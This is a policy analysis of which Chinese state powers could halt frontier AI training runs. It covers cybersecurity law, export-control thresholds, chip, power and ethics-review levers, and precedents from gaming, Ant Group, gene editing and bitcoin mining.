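Some developers also have owners who can wait for a return. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and took no outside investment until June 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for training from shopping, games and advertising. But the CAC also oversees content on the platforms that earn these three companies most of their money, so an official could use those platforms to put pressure on them, whatever happened to the filing.

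Taking a chatbot offline could even help its developer train the next model. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A company that short of chips has to divide them between customers and researchers. If the CAC closed its chatbot, the company could move some of the freed chips to training for as long as its cash lasted.

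Refusing a filing would therefore probably hurt a start-up with mostly Chinese customers much more than a rich company or a successful exporter. The effect would also be slow, while a training run can finish within months. A pause needs every frontier developer to stop at about the same time, and losing the home market would not make them do that.

### Do the newer rules reach training?

Since January 2026 the CAC has gained some new legal and policy texts to work with, and more are in preparation.

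The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amendment raised fines and extended the law's reach beyond China's borders. It also added Article 20, the law's first on AI. Under this article, the state supports algorithm research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". The article places no duty on companies, and none of the law's penalty articles refers to it, so an official could not order a training run to stop under Article 20 alone.

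Article 20 could, however, serve as the legal basis for a later rule. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, Cowhig (2026) translates an article from the Party newspaper Guangming Daily in which the law scholar Zou Xuegeng argues that Article 20 builds security into "the entire process of innovation and development". If regulators accept this reading, the CAC could cite Article 20 in a new measure on training. But Article 20 also commits the state to supporting the research that such a measure would stop. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the amendment as part of a shift towards sector-specific rules, which makes a general rule on training look less likely.

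Article 58 of the same law may be more useful. If provincial or national departments find that a network poses "relatively significant security risks", they can call in the head of the company that runs it for an interview, and the company must then make the changes they require. Article 76 defines a network as a system of computers that collects, stores, transmits and processes information, which seems to fit a training cluster. Officials could use an interview to demand that a company halt a training run. The CAC often holds such interviews before it imposes formal penalties, according to Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments*.

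Their case would be strongest if the model had already broken into other computers, because the law is about protecting networks and data. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would be harder to bring under it. The law also sets no specific penalty for ignoring an Article 58 demand, so whether the company complied would depend largely on what other consequences it feared. In an emergency, Article 60 allows temporary measures such as restricting communications in a region, with the State Council's approval, but a data centre can continue a training run without an outside connection.

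The May 2026 policy on AI agents gives regulators tools for products in use. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the CAC and sector regulators decide where agents may operate in sensitive fields, and can use filing, testing and product recalls. For office and entertainment agents, the policy relies mostly on self-assessment and industry rules. Regulators could recall a medical agent from hospitals, but its developer could continue to train the underlying model.

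The policy calls for safety during research and development as well as deployment. But it also calls for better general-purpose foundation models, so an official could hardly cite it as grounds for stopping work on them. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports Caixin's view that the policy supports the AI Plus plan, which aims for new-generation devices and agents to reach over 70 percent penetration by 2027.

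A mandatory standard on agents would bind companies more firmly than the policy does. At the end of July 2026, MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported the recent approval of a project to write one. Work on related texts is also under way:

- TC260's working group on AI safety has 89 members, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Its first meeting covered eight proposed projects for 2026 and five standards already under development, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026).
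- From 29 July to 12 August, TC260 took comments on a draft guide to how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, as Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) records.
- A 90-page report from a major standards body maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

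Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, so the finished standard could keep an unsafe agent off the Chinese market. It could affect training only if its drafters set requirements for development, such as safety tests at fixed points during a run. They have some room to do so because the agent policy calls for security standards that cover an agent's whole life cycle, including development. Officials would still need the power to order a halt to training if a model failed those tests. Article 62 of the same law provides for warnings and fines when a provider does not fix security defects in its products.

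A comprehensive AI law could give the regulator that power. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023, but the drafts known so far come from scholars. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, an influential state think tank, published a draft that August, and a group at Nanjing University has since written another, the third model law by AI Safety in China's count. Zou and Zhang thought the final law might resemble the EU's AI Act, which places stricter duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk".

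If the law required permission before a very large training run, an authority could block a model before it was trained. If the law copied the research exemption from Article 2 of the Interim Measures, the gap would remain and would be harder to close than it is in a departmental measure. Regulators narrowed the Interim Measures after one public consultation in 2023. A law that takes years to pass would give developers many more chances to ask for the same exemption.

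## Which other state powers reach training itself?

The CAC can refuse a filing or punish a public service, but neither power clearly lets it stop a training run. A large run needs chips, electricity and skilled staff, and Chinese officials have some control over all three. Most of these powers belong to bodies other than the CAC, which have used them to build up China's AI industry and keep its technology at home. There is no public record of officials using any of them to pause a frontier model.

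### Chips

A frontier training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. An Nvidia H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would need about two months to reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the scale of the largest Chinese runs according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk (2026). If officials removed half the chips, the same run would take about four months. If they only blocked new deliveries, the run would finish on time, but the shortage would affect the company's plans for its next model.

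So far Beijing has mostly interfered with chip deliveries. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. That September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs authorities were refusing entry to the more powerful H200. About two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch. Officials can evidently cut off or restore supply within days, usually without publishing an order.

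Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law also gives them a formal route. With State Council approval, MOFCOM can temporarily ban or restrict trade in particular goods or technologies that no catalogue lists, as Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* explains. The power covers imports as well as exports, so Beijing could ban foreign AI chips without passing a new law.

Official pressure to buy Chinese chips seems to have delayed at least one model, although officials weren't trying to reduce training. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei chips. After repeated technical failures, the company went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the launch was delayed.

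American restrictions show more clearly how losing computing power affects a developer. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot, which trains mostly on rented capacity abroad, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source also said capacity in China could not make up the shortfall.

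Z.ai's next flagship, with roughly three trillion parameters, may slip into 2027 or later. Meanwhile, the company has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. The delay is also partly due to American developers getting better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Even so, both cases fit Kyle Chan's point that a chip shortage delays flagship models first.

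Beijing will gain more control over supply as developers move to Chinese chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, allocates its production, giving Huawei priority. Officials could put a disobedient developer last in line for new chips, although it would still have the chips it already owned.

### Data centres, electricity and state computing

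China's Energy Conservation Law requires an energy review of large construction projects, and developers may not build or operate a project that fails it. The NDRC oversees the system, and provincial and local authorities conduct many of the reviews. The 2023 rules exempted projects that used less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, with its servers and cooling, would use roughly 120 million, so no frontier cluster is likely to avoid review.

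The reviewers assess a data centre's energy use and efficiency, not what its computers will train. Refusing a new data centre could limit a company's growth over the following years, but it would not affect a cluster that had already passed review.

Officials could stop a training run in an existing data centre by cutting off its electricity. State-owned companies operate nearly all of China's grid, so an order could take effect within hours. The cut could also disrupt hospitals and banks that rely on the same site. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training, so they could resume the run at another site. Officials would have to find out where the company was training and watch its other sites.

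The known uses of these powers on AI served industrial policy and set no rules on what companies could train. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The same month the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

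The state also pays for computing centres that universities and young companies can use at a discount. Officials could withdraw access quickly, but few frontier training runs depend on these centres. Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, have their own data centres.

### Ethics review

Ethics review applies directly to research, so it looks like the best legal basis for a halt. General rules that MOST and nine other bodies issued in 2023 require organisations to set up an ethics committee if their AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions. The committee must approve a project before work starts, and normally has 30 days to decide. It also checks on approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

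Some projects need a second review by outside experts. The 2023 list of these projects includes highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. An official could argue that a frontier model belongs in one of these categories, but the list does not mention computing power or dangerous capabilities.

The main weakness is that companies appoint the committees themselves. A committee at Alibaba or DeepSeek would have to stop its own employer's most important project, and no committee is publicly known to have done so. MIIT, which now leads on AI ethics, could strengthen the process by writing clear criteria and sending very large training runs to outside reviewers. The government has shown signs of moving in that direction. In early November 2026, the NDRC said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines,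 and one of its officials said that China intends to build in security measures during development, according to Ding and Anderson.

### Instructions to company leaders

An official can also tell a chief executive to stop training. The instruction might come in a summons, a telephone call or a meeting with a Party body, and it needs no specific legal basis. A company that depends on the state for licences, land, electricity and chips has strong reasons to obey. The state also has a seat on the board of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, because an entity linked to the CAC bought 1 percent of it in 2021 and gained the right to appoint a director.

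Officials have used informal instructions to restrict AI staff as well as chip purchases. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These limits kept expertise in China and did not slow training, but they show that officials know who the important people are and can restrict them quickly.

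An instruction could also reach training that Chinese chip or electricity controls would miss, because a company like Moonshot may use servers in another country while its managers are in Beijing. Officials would still have trouble checking whether the company had obeyed, since a training run on rented foreign servers leaves few traces in China. They would need access to the company's accounts and engineers, or help from the foreign provider.

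### What Announcement 48 covers

MOFCOM's October 2026 proposal, Announcement No. 48, contains China's most detailed official definition of a frontier model. The export catalogue it would amend already includes some AI technologies. Beijing added recommendation algorithms in 2020 after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

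Six of the 23 new AI entries are bans and 17 would require a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans cover tools that write malicious code and adapt it to avoid detection, high-performance agents for defence or core government systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category. The licensing entries include chip design, tools for finding software vulnerabilities, and methods for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips in one cluster, according to Akin.

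The licensing entry for the most advanced models covers their architecture and training methods as well as weights, checkpoints and source code. A model falls under it if it crosses any one of three thresholds:

- **At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute.** The Biden administration used the same number in a 2023 executive order. As of 20 October 2026, ChinaTalk knew of no released Chinese model estimated to have reached it, and the largest were at about a fifth of it.
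- **At least two trillion parameters.** Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 were above this line in October.
- **A place in the global top ten.** The ranking may come from major Chinese or foreign testing organisations or from large platforms. It may concern overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else.

A model can exceed one of the first two thresholds and fall well short of the other, because many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, a token being a word or part of one. Going by its name, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would be over the parameter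 threshold but at only a fifth of the compute threshold. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train on the same number of tokens.

The parameter threshold therefore covers more Chinese models for now, and it will soon cover others. Z.ai's delayed flagship would exceed it, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters. But developers choose the parameter count, so a company could avoid the threshold by staying just below two trillion.

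The compute and parameter thresholds would be more useful than the ranking for stopping a dangerous run early, because a developer knows its planned model size and approximate compute before training starts. Outsiders can rank a model only once they can test or use it, and the ministry would judge the ranking at the time of export. A model in the top ten for safety would also need a licence, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover valuable technology as much as dangerous technology.

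Press accounts differ on how the thresholds combine. The Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times describes controls on models that are trained on "important data" and have either two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. China uses the term "important data" for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. On this account, a company could avoid the controls by keeping such data out of its training set.

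In readings based on the announcement's annex, meeting any one of the three thresholds is enough. Akin joins them with "or", ChinaTalk quotes the Chinese and says the same, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal call them alternatives. Important data falls under a separate entry with its own exceptions. A model can be exempt from that entry if, for example, such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the developer meets several safety conditions, but it may still need a licence because of its size.

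### Registration, licences and open weights

The licensing rules were still a proposal in the latest legal commentary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, describes them as one, although the firm may have written the text earlier. The interim registration has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must register if they:

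- transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- license technology in China for use abroad;
- come under the ownership or control of a foreign party; or
- do anything else that MOFCOM later specifies.

Companies decide for themselves whether they need to register, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. They must give details of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects may refer to open releases and code shared within a corporate group. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision that came with interim registration.

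If the licensing rules take effect, the existing procedure for restricted technologies will presumably apply. Before signing a contract, a company applies to its provincial commerce department, and science officials review the technology. After signing, the company applies for the licence itself. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025) reports that such applications were rare and that no public register showed the results. Officials judged cases one by one and might consider a company's fame or its influence on public opinion. They would have wide discretion over an AI developer but little experience with models.

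The draft rule is lenient toward open-weight models. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, and a company that wants to publish a restricted model could get an automatic licence. In published answers, a MOFCOM spokesperson described this as roughly "report and export". ChinaTalk points out that developers therefore have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. If the final version keeps the automatic licence, MOFCOM would learn about a release but have little opportunity to prevent it.

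Companies became more cautious after the draft anyway. Ding and Anderson report that by November Alibaba and Moonshot, like Tencent, had released models with weaker offensive cyber skills. The draft may not have been the only reason. CrowdStrike, an American security company, had just reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Alibaba may have withheld its flagship model's weights partly to earn more from it. The companies changed what they released but continued to train models.

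### The ministry's case for human control

The Commerce Ministry said that its controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control". In the spokesperson's full answers, this statement follows a passage about tools that generate malicious code by themselves. The ministry was worried that terrorists or other hostile groups might use such tools against infrastructure, defence and government systems. The ministry was not explaining why a developer should stop training a powerful model.

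In the same answers, the ministry mentions the risk of AI getting out of control and calls for dialogue with other countries about it, so its concern goes beyond malicious code. But ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The lenient treatment of open weights only partly fits this reading, since publishing weights gives away much of that property. It fits a fear of dangerous models even less, because published weights can't be recalled.

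### Does the export rule reach any training?

The rule covers the transfer of technology out of China. A company in Hangzhou would not need an export licence to train a ten-trillion-parameter model on a Chinese cluster, use it internally or even sell foreigners access through an API.

To enforce the rule, however, the state would have to identify China's largest models. Officials would need a way to count the compute a company had used and people able to check the company's figures. They could use the same skills to oversee training. Their list of models would be incomplete, because a company could keep a model in China and never report it.

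The rule might apply directly to training that takes place abroad. If Moonshot sent the source code and architecture of a very large model from Beijing to a rented data centre in Europe, it could be exporting restricted technology before the run began. The ministry has promised automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres overseas, and to joint research that uses foreign resources. It has not clearly offered the same for rented servers. Officials who wanted to delay such a run might therefore refuse or hold up a licence, though the rule's final wording could remove this option.

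### What the Manus case shows

Beijing used another power, the NDRC's security review, to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus, the agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta signed the deal in December 2025, and MOFCOM examined it before the NDRC did. In March 2026, during the review, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

China could still reach the company after it moved abroad, because its founders could be in the country when officials wanted to question them and Beijing could treat technology developed in China as its own concern. The new registration rule explicitly covers such a case by requiring an exporter to register when its technology passes into foreign control. ChinaTalk concludes that similar deals would in future need an export licence, even if the company had moved its headquarters.

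But the review stopped a change of owner. Manus built agents on other companies' models, so it had no frontier training run to interrupt, and officials did not order it to stop work. The case is good evidence that Beijing will use a power far beyond its obvious limits to keep technology and talent in China, but weaker evidence that it would do so to stop a Chinese company from building something dangerous.

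### Which powers reach furthest?

The table ranks the powers by how well each could stop a large run that had already started.

| Rank | Power | Who acts | Likely speed | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction to company leaders | Regulators or Party bodies | Days | Stops it in China or abroad, if the company obeys |
| 2 | Electricity | Local governments and state grid companies | Hours | Stops it at a known site in China |
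| 3 | Chip supply | CAC, customs, MOFCOM, NDRC | Days | None, unless officials remove installed chips |
| 4 | State-funded computing | NDRC and local governments | Days or weeks | Stops it only on state-funded machines |
| 5 | Ethics review | Company committees, with MIIT in the lead | Up to 30 days | Could suspend it, but the company appoints the reviewers |
| 6 | Export control and investment review | MOFCOM and NDRC | Weeks or months | None in China; might delay training abroad |

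Instructions rank first because they don't depend on where the chips are, and because a company that resisted would risk all the other measures. Cutting electricity ranks second because it works even if a company refuses to cooperate, but a developer can save its progress and move. If the aim were to prevent the next run rather than stop the current one, chip supply would probably rank second, since a developer can't easily replace thousands of missing chips.

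State-funded computing ranks above ethics review only because officials control the machines. Ethics review could move up to third place if it had independent reviewers and a clear compute threshold, and it would have the advantage of applying before training begins. Export control has the most precise definition of a frontier model, but it ranks last because a developer can train a model that exceeds every threshold in that definition without sending anything abroad.

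## When has Beijing halted a technology before?

Chinese officials have never publicly paused a frontier model, but they have halted other activities at short notice, including chatbot launches, video games, Ant Group's planned record share sale, the use of edited embryos and cryptocurrency mining. These halts are the best available evidence of how quickly an order to pause a frontier model would take effect, who would obey it and how long it would last.

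### AI services

The delay in releasing chatbots to the Chinese public in 2023 began without a formal ban. In February, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Nikkei reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to it. Baidu unveiled its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March but opened it only to invited testers and businesses. The CAC published draft rules four weeks later. Companies could see that a public chatbot would soon need approval, and they held back until the final rules took effect on 15 August. Baidu and several others opened their chatbots to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months after Ernie Bot was unveiled.

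CNA treats the episode as proof that China can delay deployment when officials think the rules have not kept up with the technology. The delay had little effect on development. Baidu announced a stronger model, Ernie 3.5, in June, during the wait, and Alibaba published the weights of its first open Qwen model in early August.

The CAC's rules on AI services that imitate human companions had a similar effect in 2026. Officials worried that users, especially children, would become emotionally dependent on them. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, seven months after the draft. As the date approached that month, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents. The two companies withdrew a feature but kept the underlying models. Companies can bring such products back by completing the CAC's filing.

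OpenClaw was a harder target because no Chinese company controls it. The software agent, created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, reads a user's files, answers email and makes bookings by itself. It spread quickly in China in early 2026. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning staff not to install it on office computers, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. The notices were prompted by the risk that an agent with such wide access would leak data or let in attackers.

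Some notices banned the software, even on personal phones connected to an office network, and one person said that a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Others only required staff to get approval first. Employees who had already installed the software had to tell their superiors, who would check the machine and possibly remove the software.

Outside the state, officials mostly gave advice. MIIT advised users, through a vulnerability database it runs, to install only the official version of OpenClaw, give it as few permissions as possible and keep its activity logs on, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The central bank also warned the financial sector. Meanwhile, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax launched compatible tools, and a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about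 $289,000) for people building on OpenClaw.

The restrictions reached state offices within days, but their effect on overall OpenClaw use is unclear. Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that by September the United States had more copies running than China. Fading novelty could explain this just as well as the restrictions. No end date for the restrictions is publicly known.

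### Video games and Ant Group

A game company cannot sell a new title in China without a licence, so officials can stop all new releases by not issuing any. They have done this twice, first in 2018. That March, a government reorganisation moved games licensing to the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and approvals stopped at the end of the month. In August, eight ministries issued a plan to limit the number of new online games, as part of a campaign against short-sightedness in children. The licensing office announced 80 new approvals on 29 December, nine months after the last ones.

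The second freeze began after the regulator approved a batch of games on 22 July 2021. Again, it did not announce the freeze. Officials were campaigning against gaming addiction at the time, and at the end of August they limited minors to three hours of online games in a normal week. The regulator approved the next batch, of 45 games, on 11 April 2022.

Chinese game revenue grew by about 5 percent in 2018, down from 23 percent the year before, according to the industry's association. It fell by about 10 percent in 2022, though the weak economy probably also contributed. The South China Morning Post reported that some 14,000 small studios and related firms closed in the second half of 2021. Tencent and NetEase, the two largest companies, had no games in the first batch approved after either freeze, but they still earned money from games already licensed. Studios could keep developing new games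 during the freezes, and many sold them abroad.

Beijing halted Ant Group's share sale much faster. Ant, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, planned to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, more than any company had raised before. On 24 October Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. The central bank and three other regulators summoned him and two Ant executives on 2 November and published draft rules on online lending the same day. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant then stopped the Hong Kong half too. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

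Regulators had real concerns that Ant arranged so much lending while keeping little of the risk, so the speech may have affected the timing more than the outcome. The company spent more than two years restructuring, and Ma gave up control of it in January 2023. Ant had still not listed that July, when regulators fined it and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan, or nearly $1 billion.

Ant's managers could hardly have defied the order, because a company needs an exchange to sell its shares. Its payment app kept serving customers throughout. The episode is good evidence that the leadership can overrule one of China's most powerful companies within days, but Ant's programmers did not have to stop any of their work.

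### Gene-edited babies

The authorities came closest to stopping research in the case of gene editing. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter against it. Within days, the Ministry of Science and Technology ordered the people involved to suspend their work. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

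Rules from 2003 had already banned using edited embryos for reproduction, but they carried no serious penalty. Provincial investigators said He Jiankui had forged an ethics review and deliberately avoided supervision. China then tightened its law. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. Since March 2021, the Criminal Law has made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

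This ban has no end date, and no edited babies are publicly known to have been born in China since the third child from He's experiment, in 2019. An illegal birth would be easy to hide, so the absence of reports is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. As with chatbots, the law forbids a use but allows most of the research. Scientists may still edit embryos in a laboratory if they destroy them within 14 days and don't implant them.

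### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin mining is the nearest physical comparison to AI training, because both turn large amounts of electricity into computation. Miners run specialised machines that guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and whoever solves it first receives new bitcoin. A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the network's hashrate, which is the total number of guesses per second. Hashrate is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is 10^18 guesses.

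China's share of the computing power used to mine bitcoin worldwide (the hashrate) fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated these shares from the locations of miners in four mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and divide the income. The four pools covered about 37 percent of the network, so the estimates depend on the rest of the network being similar.

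Chinese Bitcoin miners were used to moving. Many ran their machines on coal power in Xinjiang, in the far north-west, during the dry season and took them to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the rains to 61.1 percent at their peak.

#### How officials shut the mines

Beijing's main motives for cracking down on bitcoin mining were energy use, carbon emissions and financial risk. In May 2021 a State Council committee on financial stability called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Some local governments had attracted miners with cheap power and tax breaks, often treating the mines as data centres. That month one region proposed tough penalties for companies involved in mining, soon after setting up a platform where the public could report them, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing,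 27 May 2021* (2021). In June, Sichuan joined Qinghai, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia in acting against mining. Its planning and energy officials had found 26 suspected mining projects and said they would close those they confirmed, as China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported.

The nationwide order came last. On 24 September the NDRC published a notice that it had signed with ten other authorities. It prohibited new mines and told provinces to phase out existing ones. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) lists its main tools:

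- Power companies may not supply miners.
- New mining projects may not receive any fiscal or financial support.
- The central government takes the ban on new mines into account when it assesses how well local governments save energy.
- Officials must distinguish mining from other digital industries, such as cloud computing and big data.

The notice ranks below a formal regulation, but other bodies reinforced it. The NDRC added mining to its list of industries to be eliminated, and courts refused to uphold mining contracts, so miners could no longer rely on the courts to recover machines or money that a partner kept.

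Officials then had to find disguised cryptocurrency mines. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the state-run Global Times, described some that posed as cloud computing or data centres to escape supervision. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reports that the NDRC said in November 2021 it would focus on industrial-scale mining and mining by state-owned organisations.

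In 2022 Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission and the city's planning commission told data centre operators to check their own sites for cryptocurrency mining, including mining by their customers, and stop any they found. Each operator had to sign a pledge by 25 June not to take part in mining. The city would enter the pledge in its public credit records, and an operator that broke it could face higher electricity prices and a mark against its credit.

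#### What happened to China's share

The ban appeared to stop Bitcoin mining in China for only two months. China's reported share of global Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). It jumped to 22.3 percent in September, making China the world's second-largest mining country, and was 21.1 percent in January 2022.

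More recent estimates from Luxor, which sells equipment and services to miners and publishes the Hashrate Index, rank China third, behind the United States and Russia. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) puts China's share of global hashrate at 14.1 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts it at 11.7 percent for the first quarter of 2026, and Philpot's third-quarter update puts it at 12.2 percent.

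| Date | China's estimated share of world hashrate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | Rauchs |
| July and August 2021 | 0% reported | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
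| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | Philpot |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

The reported zero was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers point out that miners could not have built hidden sites for 30 EH/s of machines in a month. They think it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location from the pools. Distant servers slow miners' connections and reduce their income somewhat, so as the miners grew more confident, they seem to have switched to proxies inside China, and the pools then counted them as Chinese again.

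But a large part of the shutdown was real. Analysts can estimate the whole network's hashrate from how quickly it solves the puzzles, and a miner can't distort that figure by hiding its location. The estimate dropped to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, less than a third of its level before the ban. Estimates for a single day are noisy, but a fall of that size means a great many Chinese machines were switched off in June, three months before the national notice came out.

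Many of those machines then went abroad. Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 8.2 percent in April to 18.1 percent in August. By late December the network had almost fully recovered, and in February 2022 it set a new record of 248 EH/s. The ban therefore reduced mining in China for a time, but worldwide mining recovered in about half a year.

#### How mining came back

The miners who stayed in China spread their operations across small sites and used off-grid electricity, where power companies would not notice them. Record bitcoin prices in late 2021, 2024 and 2025 gave them a strong reason to take the risk. In November 2025 Reuters reported that miners in Xinjiang were using power that the region could not easily send elsewhere. It is now common knowledge in the industry that mining never entirely left China, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025).

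China's share of mining also understates the recovery, because the world total has grown several times over. The Cambridge figures imply a network of about 150 EH/s in January 2021. If it was about the same size in April, China's 46 percent was roughly 70 EH/s. China had about 40 EH/s in January 2022, and Luxor put it at 115 EH/s by the third quarter of 2026. Five years into the ban, miners in China may well be doing more computation than before it, although the Cambridge and Luxor estimates may not be strictly comparable. The miners probably need less electricity for each guess, since newer machines are far more efficient.

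Officials were still closing Bitcoin mines in December 2025, when about 400,000 machines in Xinjiang shut down, according to Philpot's first-quarter update. Luxor's estimate of China's mining computing power fell by 20 EH/s over the same period. That works out to only 50 trillion guesses a second per machine, about a quarter of what a new one can do. Either the machines were old, many came back quickly, or the count is too high.

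China's hashrate was 8 percent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the American and world totals were higher. Philpot attributes China's decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. In the latest quarter, though, China's hashrate fell 4 percent while the whole network's fell 6 percent, mainly because bitcoin's price had halved. Some Chinese mines that officials never found may now be closing because of the low price.

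### How the cases compare

| Case | Product or research? | Who had to stop? | Motive | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2023 | Product | A few dozen developers at most | Domestic: control of content | Rules took effect and launches began |
| Game approvals, 2018 | Product | Thousands of studios | Domestic: reorganisation, then children's health | Approvals resumed after nine months |
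| Game approvals, 2021–22 | Product | Thousands of studios | Domestic: addiction among children | Approvals resumed after almost nine months |
| Ant Group, 2020 | Share sale | One company | Domestic: financial risk and political control | Restructuring and a fine, without a listing |
| Gene editing, from 2018 | Medical use of research | One team, then every laboratory and clinic | Domestic, after an international outcry | Still in force |
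| Mining, from 2021 | Industrial computing | Thousands of miners | Domestic: energy, emissions and financial risk | Still in force, with much hidden mining |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Use of a product | State offices and banks | Domestic: data security | No known end |
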